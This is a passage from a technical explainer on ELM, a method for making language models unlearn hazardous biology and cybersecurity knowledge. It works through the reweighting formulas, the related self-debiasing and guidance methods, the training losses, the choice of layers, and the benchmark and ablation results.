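The products add up to 1.75, which is $Z_t$. The technical term ends up at 0.09, lower than its probability of 0.2 under the novice prompt. The result overshoots because the formula moves the base model by the whole distance from expert to novice, and the base model was already closer to the novice than the expert prompt is. If the base model's probabilities had matched those under the expert prompt, the result at $\eta=1$ would have been the novice's probabilities.

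The alternative prompt also affects what counts as part of the concept. If $c_+$ describes a novice, the word "plasmid" becomes less likely because novices rarely use it. If $c_+$ is "The following text is about general biology", "plasmid" is likely under both prompts, so its ratio is close to one and its probability hardly changes. The second choice would protect ordinary biology better but would also leave a writer's general laboratory skill in place.

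### Why tilting tokens differs from tilting texts

The formula for whole texts and the formula for single tokens look alike, but they generally give different distributions. Let $r_t$ be the ratio of the two prompted probabilities for the token at position $t$. Tilting whole texts multiplies all the token factors together and rescales once. Tilting each token rescales at every position:

$$p_{\text{text}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_t p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,r_t^{\eta}\qquad\qquad p_{\text{token}}(x)=\prod_t \frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,r_t^{\eta}}{Z_t}$$

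$Z$ is the same for all texts, but each $Z_t$ depends on the tokens before position $t$. The product of the $Z_t$ therefore varies between texts, and rescaling cannot remove it.

A two-token text shows the effect. Suppose the first token is "The" or "This", each with probability 0.5 under all three versions of the prompt. After "The", the next token has the probabilities in the table above. After "This", the base model gives a technical term probability 0.9 and an ordinary word 0.1. The expert prompt gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice prompt gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The products after "This" are 0.45 and 0.3, which sum to a $Z_t$ of 0.75, compared with 1.75 after "The".

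Tilting token by token leaves "The" and "This" at 0.5 each as the first token, because the classifier has no evidence about it yet. Tilting whole texts raises "The" to 0.7 and lowers "This" to 0.3, because "This" usually leads to technical language. The overall probability of a technical term falls from 0.75 in the base model to 0.34 with token tilting and 0.24 with text tilting.

To match the whole-text distribution, each next token would need an extra factor, the average of the ratios over everything that might follow it. Summing over all continuations is impossible in practice, but a separately trained predictor can estimate the result. Without that factor, a model can generate innocent-looking words that lead to a sentence only an expert could finish. The two distributions are the same when $Z_t$ does not vary, for instance at $\eta=1$ if the base model's probabilities equal those under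 the $c_-$ prompt. ELM's formula is written for texts, but the method works with next-token predictions, so its target is the token-by-token distribution.

### Self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used a prompt in this way to make language models less toxic. They placed a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" before the input, which made threatening words more likely. Then they subtracted the prompted probability of each word from its ordinary one and reduced the words for which the result was negative:

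$$\Delta(i)=p(i\mid x_{<t})-p(i\mid c_-,x_{<t}),\qquad \tilde p(i\mid x_{<t})\propto p(i\mid x_{<t})\times\begin{cases}1 & \Delta(i)\ge 0\\ e^{\lambda\Delta(i)} & \Delta(i)<0\end{cases}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reweighting. Words that the prompt does not make more likely keep the same probabilities relative to one another, as they do under Eldan and Russinovich's ReLU.

Schick and colleagues give three reasons for not asking the model directly for text without threats. Language models of the time often handled negation badly, and the indirect method makes it easy to act against several kinds of offensive content at once. The third reason, which they consider the most important, is that a writer who begins with "The following text is not racist" is probably about to write something connected with racism, so the instruction would change the probability of every word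 and make the text more likely to touch on racism.

The method reduced offensive content in the output of GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,225 prompts that tend to make language models produce toxic text. Without the method, an automated scorer found each of six kinds of offensive content in an average of 39.4 percent of outputs. That fell to 28.8 percent with $\lambda=10$ and 17.6 percent with $\lambda=100$. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at the lower setting and 21.4 at the higher one. On a sample of 100 prompts, human raters also found about half as much offensive content at the higher setting, and they rated the text slightly more fluent than text generated without the method.

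The formula uses a difference where Bayes' rule gives a ratio, and this matters for rare words. If the prompt raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the word becomes a hundred times as likely, but the difference is only about 0.01. With $\lambda=10$, self-debiasing cuts such a word's probability by 9 percent before rescaling, whereas dividing by the ratio would cut it by 99 percent. Most technical terms are rare in this sense, so the ratio suits hazardous knowledge better. Schick and colleagues also point out that their method evaluates a word using only the text before it, although a word that looks bad may turn out to be harmless once the sentence is complete. They suggest beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once, as a partial remedy.

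### Classifier-free guidance

The ratio in its Bayesian form came from image generation. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, with a neural network predicting at each step which part of the picture is noise. Dhariwal and Nichol had improved the results in 2021 by adding an external classifier $p(c\mid z)$, which scored how well the unfinished image $z$ matched the requested class. The sampling then followed approximately the distribution

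$$\tilde p(z\mid c)\propto p(z\mid c)\,p(c\mid z)^{w}$$

with $w$ as the strength. Such a classifier has to learn from noisy images, so an ordinary image classifier will not do. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, replaced it with the implicit classifier $p(z\mid c)/p(z)$, which turns the expression into $p(z\mid c)^{1+w}/p(z)^{w}$. For the predicted noise $\epsilon$, this becomes

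$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z)$$

One network makes both predictions. During training, Ho and Salimans removed the class label from a random share of the images, so the network also learned to make predictions without one. Removing 10 or 20 percent of the labels worked about equally well, but removing half worked worse.

Guidance makes the generated images less varied. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, raising $w$ from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score from 54 to 260. This score rewards images that a classifier can easily recognise. The FID, which measures the distance between the set of generated images and the set of real ones, was best at 1.55 with $w=0.1$ and worsened to 26.2 at $w=4$. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off and reports that classifier-free guidance gives much better images in practice than guidance with a separate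 classifier.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the method over to language models, with the prompt as the class:

$$\log\hat p(i\mid x_{<t},c)=\log p(i\mid x_{<t})+\gamma\left[\log p(i\mid x_{<t},c)-\log p(i\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

before rescaling. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 ignores the prompt, 1 is ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Language models need no special training for this. Their training texts come in pieces of limited length, so they already know how to continue a passage whose beginning is missing.

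At $\gamma=1.5$, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model improved from 73.6 to 81.3 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Scores on most other benchmarks also improved, but two gave mixed results. In tests of step-by-step arithmetic, mild guidance raised accuracy. Strong guidance still produced answers in the right format, but more of them were wrong, so text can fit its prompt better while its content gets worse.

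Sanchez and colleagues also used a negative prompt $\bar c$ to describe text that the model should move away from:

$$\log\hat p(i\mid x_{<t},c,\bar c)=\log p(i\mid x_{<t},\bar c)+\gamma\left[\log p(i\mid x_{<t},c)-\log p(i\mid x_{<t},\bar c)\right]$$

The bracket is the same as ELM's, with $c$ as $c_+$ and $\bar c$ as $c_-$, but this formula starts from the model under the negative prompt, while ELM's starts from the unprompted base model. ELM's formula suits unlearning better because a token that is equally likely under both prompts keeps its base weight. Sanchez and colleagues treat the products of token probabilities as proportional to the tilted probability of the whole text, which leaves out the varying factors $Z_t$.

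### Erasing concepts from image models

Self-debiasing and classifier-free guidance act while a model is generating, so anyone who controls the software can switch them off. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used the implicit classifier to change the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They divided the original model's distribution by the classifier:

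$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{p(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}\;\propto\;p(x)\left[\frac{p(x)}{p(x\mid c)}\right]^{\eta}$$

The second expression follows from Bayes' rule and is the two-prompt form with an empty prompt as $c_+$. For the predicted noise at step $t$ it gives the training target

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon(x_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon(x_t,t)\right]$$

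A frozen copy of the model supplies both predictions on the right, one with the name of the concept and one without. The trained model learns to produce their combination when it receives the name. The method needs no images of the concept because the model itself generates the partly finished pictures used for training. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline.

How widely a concept disappears depends on which layers are trained, not only on the target. When Gandikota and colleagues trained only the layers that connect the prompt to the image, Van Gogh's style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other styles barely changed. Training the other layers also removed parts of his style from other artists' pictures. Gandikota and colleagues preferred this wider effect for nudity, which can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

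An empty prompt doesn't specify what should replace the concept, and later work has questioned its use as a target. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) found that methods based on negative guidance struggled to remove nudity beyond a certain point and speculates that the training target is the cause. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) instead searches for a replacement for each erased concept, choosing a mixture of the concepts closest to it in the model's text representation. The choice of $c_+$ in ELM serves the same purpose, but a person makes it in words.

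Applying each formula to the three-token example shows how much their differences matter. Here $p$, $e$ and $n$ are the base, expert and novice probabilities.

| Formula, before rescaling | Technical term | Ordinary word | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, $p$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Novice prompt alone, $n$ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Self-debiasing with the expert prompt, $\lambda=10$ | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
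| Negative prompt, $e(n/e)^{1.5}$ | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Image-erasure formula, $p(p/e)$ | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ELM, $p(n/e)$ | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

Division using only the expert prompt lowers the technical term's probability to 0.36. Adding the novice prompt lowers it further to 0.09, so much of ELM's effect in this example depends on how well the model imitates a novice.

### When the classifier is wrong

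Ho and Salimans warned that reversing a generative model by Bayes' rule does not necessarily give a good classifier. They cite earlier work in which classifiers trained for the task generally beat those derived from generative models, even in artificial cases where the generative model had the right form for the data. When the form is wrong, as it must be for real images or language, there is no theoretical guarantee that the derived classifier will be good. A classifier trained for the task only has to learn what separates the classes, whereas $p(x\mid c)$ has to account for everything in the text, including its grammar, style and layout. Much of this cancels in the ratio of the two prompts' probabilities, but only to the extent that the prompts affect it equally.

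Diffusion models have the further problem that the difference between the two noise predictions may not correspond to any classifier. Language models avoid this problem because their outputs are proper probabilities. The ratio therefore always exists, though it may not measure the right thing.

Schick and colleagues tested whether language models can detect offensive text. They showed each model a sentence and asked "Does the above text contain a threat?", or the same question about one of five other attributes. Then they compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". The smallest GPT-2 model was no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL reached 72.7 percent accuracy on average, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model reached 87.3 percent.

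These figures are only weak evidence about ELM's classifier. A model could be good at answering a question and poor at assigning probabilities under two prompts, or the reverse. The test was also fairly easy, because it used the sentences that an automated scorer had rated most and least likely to have the attribute. That scorer is imperfect. In an earlier study, its toxicity ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with those of human annotators.

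The effects of changing the template's wording were hard to predict. Replacing single words had little effect, but removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced accuracy for almost all the models. When Schick and colleagues asked about "toxic language" without explaining the term, the smaller models' accuracy fell to chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

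The self-debiasing experiments are closer to ELM because they used the description as a prefix and compared probabilities as the classifier. Replacing the full descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "violent" made the method less effective. Even at $\lambda=100$, offensive content fell only to 22.3 percent with keywords, compared with 20.8 percent with the full descriptions at $\lambda=50$.

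A clear prompt can also describe the wrong class. Schick and colleagues tried self-debiasing on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. With prompts about discrimination, RoBERTa's overall score improved from 65.5 to 58.8 percent, but its score on the pairs about sexual orientation worsened from 64.3 to 67.9. A likely reason is that in some of those pairs both sentences are discriminatory, one against gay people and the other against straight people, so the prompt described a quality they shared.

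An unlearning prompt could fail in the same way. If the expert prompt reads like the start of a journal article and the novice prompt like the start of a forum post, the ratio will also measure formality, and the target distribution will discourage formal writing along with virology. If neither prompt changes the model's predictions, the ratio is 1 for every token and the target distribution is the same as the base model's.

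The novice prompt is the less reliable of the two when a model has trouble leaving out what it knows. Suppose that in the three-token example the model, prompted as a novice, still gives the technical term a probability of 0.7, an ordinary word 0.2 and an expression of doubt 0.1. Reweighting then lowers the technical term's probability only from 0.6 to 0.47. A prompt about novices can also make the model more likely to mention novices in its text. Gandikota and colleagues print one output from an ELM-trained model in which a question about a cancer-causing virus leads to remarks about computer viruses and then to "does the novice writer really not know the connection". This reads like commentary on a novice instead of a novice's answer, though it is a single example and other parts of the training may have contributed to it.

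Because the expert probability is in the denominator, small errors in the prompted probabilities can cause large errors in the ratio. A stray token with a base probability of 0.001 might get 0.0001 under the expert prompt and 0.01 under the novice prompt. Its ratio would be 100, and if it were added to the example, its probability would be about 5 percent at $\eta=1$. Probability estimates for such rare tokens are unlikely to be precise. Self-debiasing is safer here because its factor never exceeds one. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes lacks coherence and suggest that the reweighting may be too aggressive.

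If the model fails to recognise the concept, reweighting leaves the text unchanged. A laboratory instruction to incubate a sample overnight may be equally likely in a vaccine protocol and in a plan for a weapon. If both prompts give it the same probability, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, however dangerous the surrounding document is. The same happens when a writer describes a pathogen without naming it and the model does not recognise it.

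The GPT-2 results suggest that a model can fail to recognise a kind of text it is able to write. Models in that family readily produce toxic text, but the smaller ones could not identify "toxic language" better than chance. Larger models did better in the 2021 test. Gandikota and colleagues also found that ELM needed no separate training for fluency on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. This is consistent with larger models being more accurate classifiers, but fluent output is only indirect evidence of that.

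## Training the weights to match the reweighted distribution

To compute the tilted distribution for one token, a model has to run three times: without a prompt, with the expert prompt and with the novice prompt. ELM does these runs during training and changes the weights so that a single run without a prompt then gives roughly the tilted distribution. Gandikota and colleagues posted the method in 2024 and published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

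Training one model to imitate another's output is a form of distillation. Researchers had already distilled prompts by prompting a model to behave more safely and then training it to behave that way without the prompt. Distilling only the novice prompt would be simpler than ELM but weaker. In the earlier three-token example, it would lower the technical term's probability from 0.6 to 0.2, while the tilted distribution lowers it to 0.09 at $\eta=1$.

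### The erase loss

The frozen base model processes a paragraph about a virus from the forget set once on its own, once after the expert prompt $c_-$ and once after the novice prompt $c_+$. Each run gives log-probabilities for the next token at every position. The prompted runs also give predictions for the prompt's tokens, which have to be discarded so that the paragraph's positions line up in all three runs. At each position, the implementation then computes $\log p+\eta(\log p_+-\log p_-)$ for every token in the vocabulary and applies a softmax to get the target $p^*$.

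The adapted model, which is the same network with its low-rank adapters switched on, processes the paragraph without a prompt and gives probabilities $q$. The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{erase}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\sum_t\sum_i p^*(i\mid x_{<t})\,\log q(i\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

The loss at each position does not depend on which token actually comes next in the paragraph, because the forget set only supplies contexts. ELM therefore does not lower the probability of words like "the" and "of" just because they appear in the forget set, whereas gradient ascent does. ELM also trains on the whole distribution, while Eldan and Russinovich trained only on the most likely token.

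Gandikota and colleagues write the cross-entropy with the adapted model first and the target second, the order common software libraries use. Reading it as the $H(p,q)$ defined earlier would swap the two distributions, and the loss would then be lowest when the adapted model gave all its probability to the target's most likely token.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $q_i-p^*_i$. In the three-token example, the adapted model starts with the base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is 0.09, 0.57 and 0.34. The derivatives are 0.51 for the technical term, −0.27 for the ordinary word and −0.24 for the expression of doubt. A training step lowers the first logit and raises the other two, and all three derivatives reach zero when the model matches the target. ELM therefore has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent. In this example the loss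 starts at 1.52, and its minimum is 0.90, the entropy of the target.

The target has to come from the frozen model. If an implementation took the unprompted probabilities from the adapted model instead and kept the same prompt ratios, the target would keep changing as the model trained. Once the technical term's probability had fallen to 0.09, the formula would produce a new target of about 0.005, then a lower one, and the training would never settle.

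### The retain loss

The retain loss applies the same kind of cross-entropy to texts from the retain set, with the base model's own probabilities as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{retain}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\sum_t\sum_i p(i\mid x_{<t})\,\log q(i\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

An untrained adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so this loss starts at its minimum and has no effect until the erase loss has changed predictions on retain-set text. Its target is the base model's distribution rather than the actual next token, so it doesn't teach the model the retain texts.

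Some contexts fit both sets, such as an opening sentence about how cells copy DNA. If the same context appears equally often in each, the weighted sum of the two losses is lowest at a mixture of their targets:

$$q=\frac{\lambda_1 p^*+\lambda_2 p}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights of the erase and retain losses. With equal weights, the technical term in the example would end up at 0.34, halfway between 0.6 and 0.09. Overlap between the sets therefore weakens the erasure without making the training unstable.

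### The fluency loss

The erase loss trains the model only on contexts that an expert wrote. When a user asks the finished model about a virus, the model has to continue from the words it has already generated as well as from the question. A technical question followed by a novice's half-finished answer is unlikely to appear in the forget set, so the model has probably had no training on how to continue it. Small errors can then build up. If each token had a 2 percent chance of making the text incoherent, 87 percent of hundred-token answers would become incoherent at some point. Gandikota and colleagues show an answer to a virology question from a model trained without the fluency loss, and it consists entirely of dots.

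To fill this gap, ELM generates the missing contexts and trains on them:

1. Take a prompt $X_p$ from the forget set.
2. Add a sentence that calls the subject harmful and proposes a more enjoyable one. Gandikota and colleagues use several paraphrases of it.
3. Let the frozen model continue from there, drawing each new token from the tilted distribution. This takes three runs per token.
4. Run the adapted model on the whole sequence and compare its probabilities with the tilted ones, counting only the newly generated tokens.

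With $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the generated tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{fluency}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_i p^*(i\mid X_p,x_{<t})\,\log q(i\mid X_p,x_{<t})\right]$$

Leaving $X_p$ out of the count matters because the prompt contains the material to unlearn. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full sequence would teach the model to write expert questions along with innocent answers.

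The frozen model generates the text, so an implementation can produce all of it before training begins. Training uses this text in place of text from the adapted model. The two may differ considerably early in training, but they should become more similar as the adapted model approaches the target.

Some details of this step are ambiguous. The sum starts at the second generated token, although the accompanying explanation covers all the generated tokens. Gandikota and colleagues write that the sampling guides the text towards $c_-$, but they must mean $c_+$, since $c_-$ is the concept to erase. They also write that the generated tokens should serve as "positive conditioning" and not as harmful context, so it is unclear whether the run with the expert prompt should include them. The formula conditions the whole target on these tokens, which suggests including them in all three runs.

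The added sentence also changes what the model learns. An ELM-trained model's reply to a question about Metasploit, a tool for testing computer security, proposed moving "from this hazardous topic to a more pleasant conversation". If the added sentence counted only as part of the prompt, the loss would not directly train the model to write it. The model may have learned this wording because the training covered that sentence too, or because the sampled text repeated it. A reply that describes a subject as hazardous is closer to a refusal than to ignorance, which conflicts with the aim that an unlearned model should behave as if it had never encountered the concept. Gandikota and colleagues note, though, that a developer can change the behaviour by changing the prompts.

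### The whole procedure

ELM minimises the weighted sum of the three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{erase}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{retain}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{fluency}$$

In outline, with CE for cross-entropy, the algorithm is:

```
attach adapters to the chosen layers; freeze all other weights

tilted(text):
    a = log-probabilities from base(text)
    b = log-probabilities from base(novice prompt + text)
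    c = log-probabilities from base(expert prompt + text)
    return softmax(a + eta * (b - c))

for each training step:
    X = text from the forget set
    R = text from the retain set

    erase  = CE(target: tilted(X), prediction: adapted(X))
    retain = CE(target: base(R),   prediction: adapted(R))

    P = prompt from the forget set + change-of-subject sentence
    G = tokens sampled one by one from tilted(P + G so far)
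    fluency = CE(target: tilted(P + G), prediction: adapted(P + G)),
              counting only the tokens in G

    total = lambda1*erase + lambda2*retain + lambda3*fluency
    adjust the adapters to lower the total
```

Here "base" is the network with its adapters switched off and "adapted" is the same network with them switched on, so only one copy has to be held in memory. The paper doesn't give the learning rate, the batch size or the length of the generated text. Anyone repeating the work has to take these from the published code or find them by trial.

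When Gandikota and colleagues tested models saved at intervals during training, knowledge of the concept dropped suddenly about halfway through and then declined slowly. A developer who checked only the first third of a run might therefore wrongly conclude that the method had failed. Knowledge of biology took longer to disappear than knowledge of cybersecurity, and they suggest this may be because the model knew more biology to begin with.

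### Texts and prompts

For hazardous subjects, Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 biology texts and 1,000 cybersecurity texts from the forget corpora that Li and colleagues released with the WMDP questions. For Harry Potter, they used 3,000 extracts from the novels. Each text was at most 700 characters long, or about 175 tokens of ordinary English. The biology set therefore contains fewer than a million tokens, a tiny fraction of the model's original training data.

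The retain set can be general or specific. Gandikota and colleagues suggest WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or the WMDP team's corpus of harmless biology. WikiText does little to protect ordinary virology because few of its articles are about it. The biology corpus protects it better, but more of its contexts resemble those in the forget set, and on those contexts the erase and retain losses conflict.

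The expert prompt begins "You are an expert in" and continues with keywords for the concept. For the other prompt, Gandikota and colleagues give as examples "novice in bioweapons", "expert in biology", and a sentence stating that the following text reflects no knowledge of bioweapons. This other prompt is optional, and without it the formula is the same as the one for image models.

A developer therefore describes the concept twice, in the prompts and in the forget set. The prompts determine which tokens become less likely, and the forget set determines the passages on which the model learns this. If the forget set includes a harmless passage about cell division, the two prompts may give it similar probabilities, and the target then stays close to the base model unless $\eta$ is very large. If the forget set omits a dangerous technique, good prompts cannot make up for it, because the erase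 loss never applies them to that technique.

### Which layers to change

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, which then processes it. Earlier studies found that these perceptrons hold much of a model's factual knowledge, especially in the early and middle layers. Gandikota and colleagues attach adapters to both parts.

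In Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, adapters on earlier layers erased the concept more effectively than adapters on later ones. Layers 4 to 7 gave the best balance between erasing the concept and preserving other abilities. Varying the adapters' rank showed no clear trend, and low ranks worked about as well as high ones. The final configuration used rank 4 and $\eta = 500$.

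A plausible reason for the advantage of early layers is that they act before the model has finished retrieving facts about its subject. An adapter in a late layer receives activations that may already contain the answer and can only keep it out of the output, whereas an early adapter can prevent the answer from reaching the activations. The losses depend only on output probabilities and don't distinguish between these results, so only the developer's placement of the adapters can favor the second.

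The evidence for layers 4 to 7 comes from one model. Gandikota and colleagues used the same settings in all their later experiments, including those on other models. Most of those models were similar in size, and a network with 80 layers might need a different range.

The resulting adapter is small, taking up only 5.25 megabytes in *elm-zephyr-7b-beta*, the version of Zephyr released by Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group behind ELM. That is almost exactly the size of the 1.31 million 32-bit numbers a rank-4 adapter needs to cover every weight matrix in four layers of this network. This is about 0.02 percent of the model's parameters. All the other weights stay the same, including those in later layers that may also store facts about the concept.

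### Training compared with reweighting during generation

A developer could skip the training and apply the formula each time the model generates a token, but a 300-token answer would then take 900 runs of the model instead of 300. ELM does its extra computation during training. For a rough estimate, suppose forget, retain and generated texts all average 175 tokens, and updating the adapters on a text takes as much computation as three ordinary runs on it. One pass through the 5,000 biology texts would then take about as much computation as 14 million one-token runs. Since reweighting adds two runs per token, training would use less computation overall after about 7 million generated tokens, or 23,000 answers of 300 tokens, which a widely used chatbot would soon exceed.

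Training also makes the change selective. Reweighting every token would affect unrelated text such as a cake recipe, because an expert prompt and a novice prompt can change how a model writes about anything. Without training, the developer would need a separate test to decide when to apply the formula. ELM uses the formula as its target on the forget set and the base model on the retain set, so the trained model can learn to tell the two kinds of text apart. When asked for a chocolate cake recipe, the ELM-trained Zephyr listed the same ingredients as the original model and added chocolate chips. Training may still affect unrelated answers. The trained model named both moons of Mars correctly but placed Phobos 9,376 miles above the planet, while the original model gave 9,377 kilometres. We can't tell from one sampled answer whether the training caused the mistake.

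Training puts the change in the weights, so users get it whatever generation software they run. This is the most important advantage for a developer who publishes a model. Bau Lab's *ELM* (2024), a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains versions of Zephyr, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. In *ELM Zephyr-7B-Beta Model Card*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues generate text from the Zephyr version with one ordinary command, without any prompts or special sampling.

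They can still remove Zephyr's adapter, which comes as a separate file. A developer whose original weights are not public can prevent this by adding $BA$ to the original matrices and releasing only the sums. This would not help with Zephyr, because its original weights are already public.

A developer who trains an adapter gives up the guarantee that the formula applies everywhere. Reweighting during generation computes the formula afresh for any text, in any language that the model can classify. A trained adapter has matched it only on the training texts and has to generalise from there. If the forget set contains only English articles, nothing in the loss requires the same behaviour for a question in French or for a request to write computer code that carries out the same task. The training extracts are also limited to 700 characters, so a question that comes after ten pages of conversation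 is far outside the training data. Even on the training texts the match is only approximate, because a few small matrices have to minimise three losses at once.

Training also fixes the value of $\eta$ and the prompts. With reweighting during generation, a developer could use $\eta=0$ for an approved virologist and a higher value for the public, or rewrite a prompt that turned out to describe the wrong class. After ELM training, the developer can switch the adapter off for the virologist, but using another nonzero value of $\eta$ or a different prompt requires training a new adapter. Halving the adapter's output would weaken its effect but would not give the distribution for half the value of $\eta$, because later layers respond nonlinearly to that output.

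## What the experiments with self-classification found

A trained adapter only approximates the tilted distribution, so how well ELM works has to be measured. Gandikota and colleagues applied it to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested each on the multiple-choice questions of WMDP and MMLU. They also had each model write up to 500 tokens answering WMDP questions and computed the perplexity of that text under a second model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the values before and after unlearning, with accuracy in percent.

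| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 6.0 → 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 | 10.5 → 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 9.1 → 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 3.6 → 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
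| Llama-3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 | 2.8 → 4.8 |

Gandikota and colleagues call the WMDP scores near-random, which is fair for cybersecurity but generous for biology. A model that guessed on all 1,273 biology questions would score within 2.4 points of 25 percent 19 times out of 20, and all six models score above that range. Llama-3-70B scores 33.7 percent, about what a model would get if it knew one answer in nine and guessed the rest. The same calculation gives about three answers in four for its score before unlearning, so ELM removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from general knowledge that helps the model rule out implausible options.

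The fairest comparison with RMU is on Zephyr, because Gandikota and colleagues used the version that RMU's developers had released. That model scored 30.5 percent on biology, 27.3 on cybersecurity and 57.5 on MMLU, all within a point of ELM. On Zephyr, the two methods differ mainly in the perplexity of their text, which was 24.8 for RMU and 10.9 for ELM. A third method, RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, matched ELM on biology but left the cybersecurity score at 37.7 percent and cut the MMLU score to 53.3.

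ELM's lead looks much larger on the other models, where Gandikota and colleagues had to choose RMU's settings themselves. Their RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 46.2 percent on biology, with MMLU down to 56.5. Two later papers report much better results for RMU on the same model. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 27.8 percent with MMLU at 59.7, and *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.4 percent with MMLU at 59.1. Gandikota and colleagues fixed the length of RMU's random vector at 6.5, while Xu and colleagues tried 5, 50 and 500. Much of ELM's apparent lead on this model therefore probably comes from poor settings for RMU.

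### What the perplexity figures can show

A perplexity of 10.9 means that the second model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 11, and 24.8 means about 1 in 25. High perplexity can be a sign of garbled text, but poor text can also score low. In one of the ablations below, a model answered a question about vaccines by repeating "crefactor" with a rising number beside it. That variant's perplexity was 9.5, better than ELM's.

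The Llama-3-8B row in the table shows the same problem. Unlearning halved the perplexity of this model's text, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that GPT-4o marked out of ten, fell from 5.6 to 4.8. The second model is also a Llama model and may predict text from others in the family more easily, so it is safer to compare methods on one model than to compare models. Even on one model, ELM doesn't always have the lowest perplexity. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct its perplexity was 7.4, against 3.0 for RMU and 3.5 for RepNoise, though those two methods left much more of the knowledge in place and so changed the model's answers less.

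*OBLIVIATE* (2025), which presents a rival method, used GPT-4o to score fluency directly. The original Zephyr averaged 2.97, ELM 2.99 and RMU 2.92, while a model ruined by gradient ascent got 1.00. ELM and RMU score almost the same on this measure, despite the large gap between them in perplexity. Perplexity may exaggerate the difference, or GPT-4o's scores may be too coarse to detect it.

### Removing one part at a time

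Gandikota and colleagues retrained Zephyr with parts of the method removed or replaced. They tested a random erase target by replacing the tilted distribution with a random vector, and random fluency text by using passages from WikiText.

| Training | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
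| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 13.1 |
| Both random | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 9.5 |

Without the retain loss, the model scores at or near chance on everything, including MMLU. Its biology score of 24.3 percent is the lowest in the table, but that isn't useful because the model has lost its other abilities too. Removing the fluency loss lowers the biology score by two points but nearly triples the perplexity, so the fluency loss keeps the text readable while slightly weakening the erasure.

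The random erase target is the best test of the implicit classifier, because it keeps the other two losses and changes what the model learns on forget-set text. The biology score is much lower with the classifier, at 29.7 percent, than with the random target, at 57.9 percent. On cybersecurity, the random target does almost as well as the classifier, at 28.7 percent compared with 27.2 percent. The low cybersecurity scores are therefore weak evidence that self-classification matters, and the case for it depends on the biology result.

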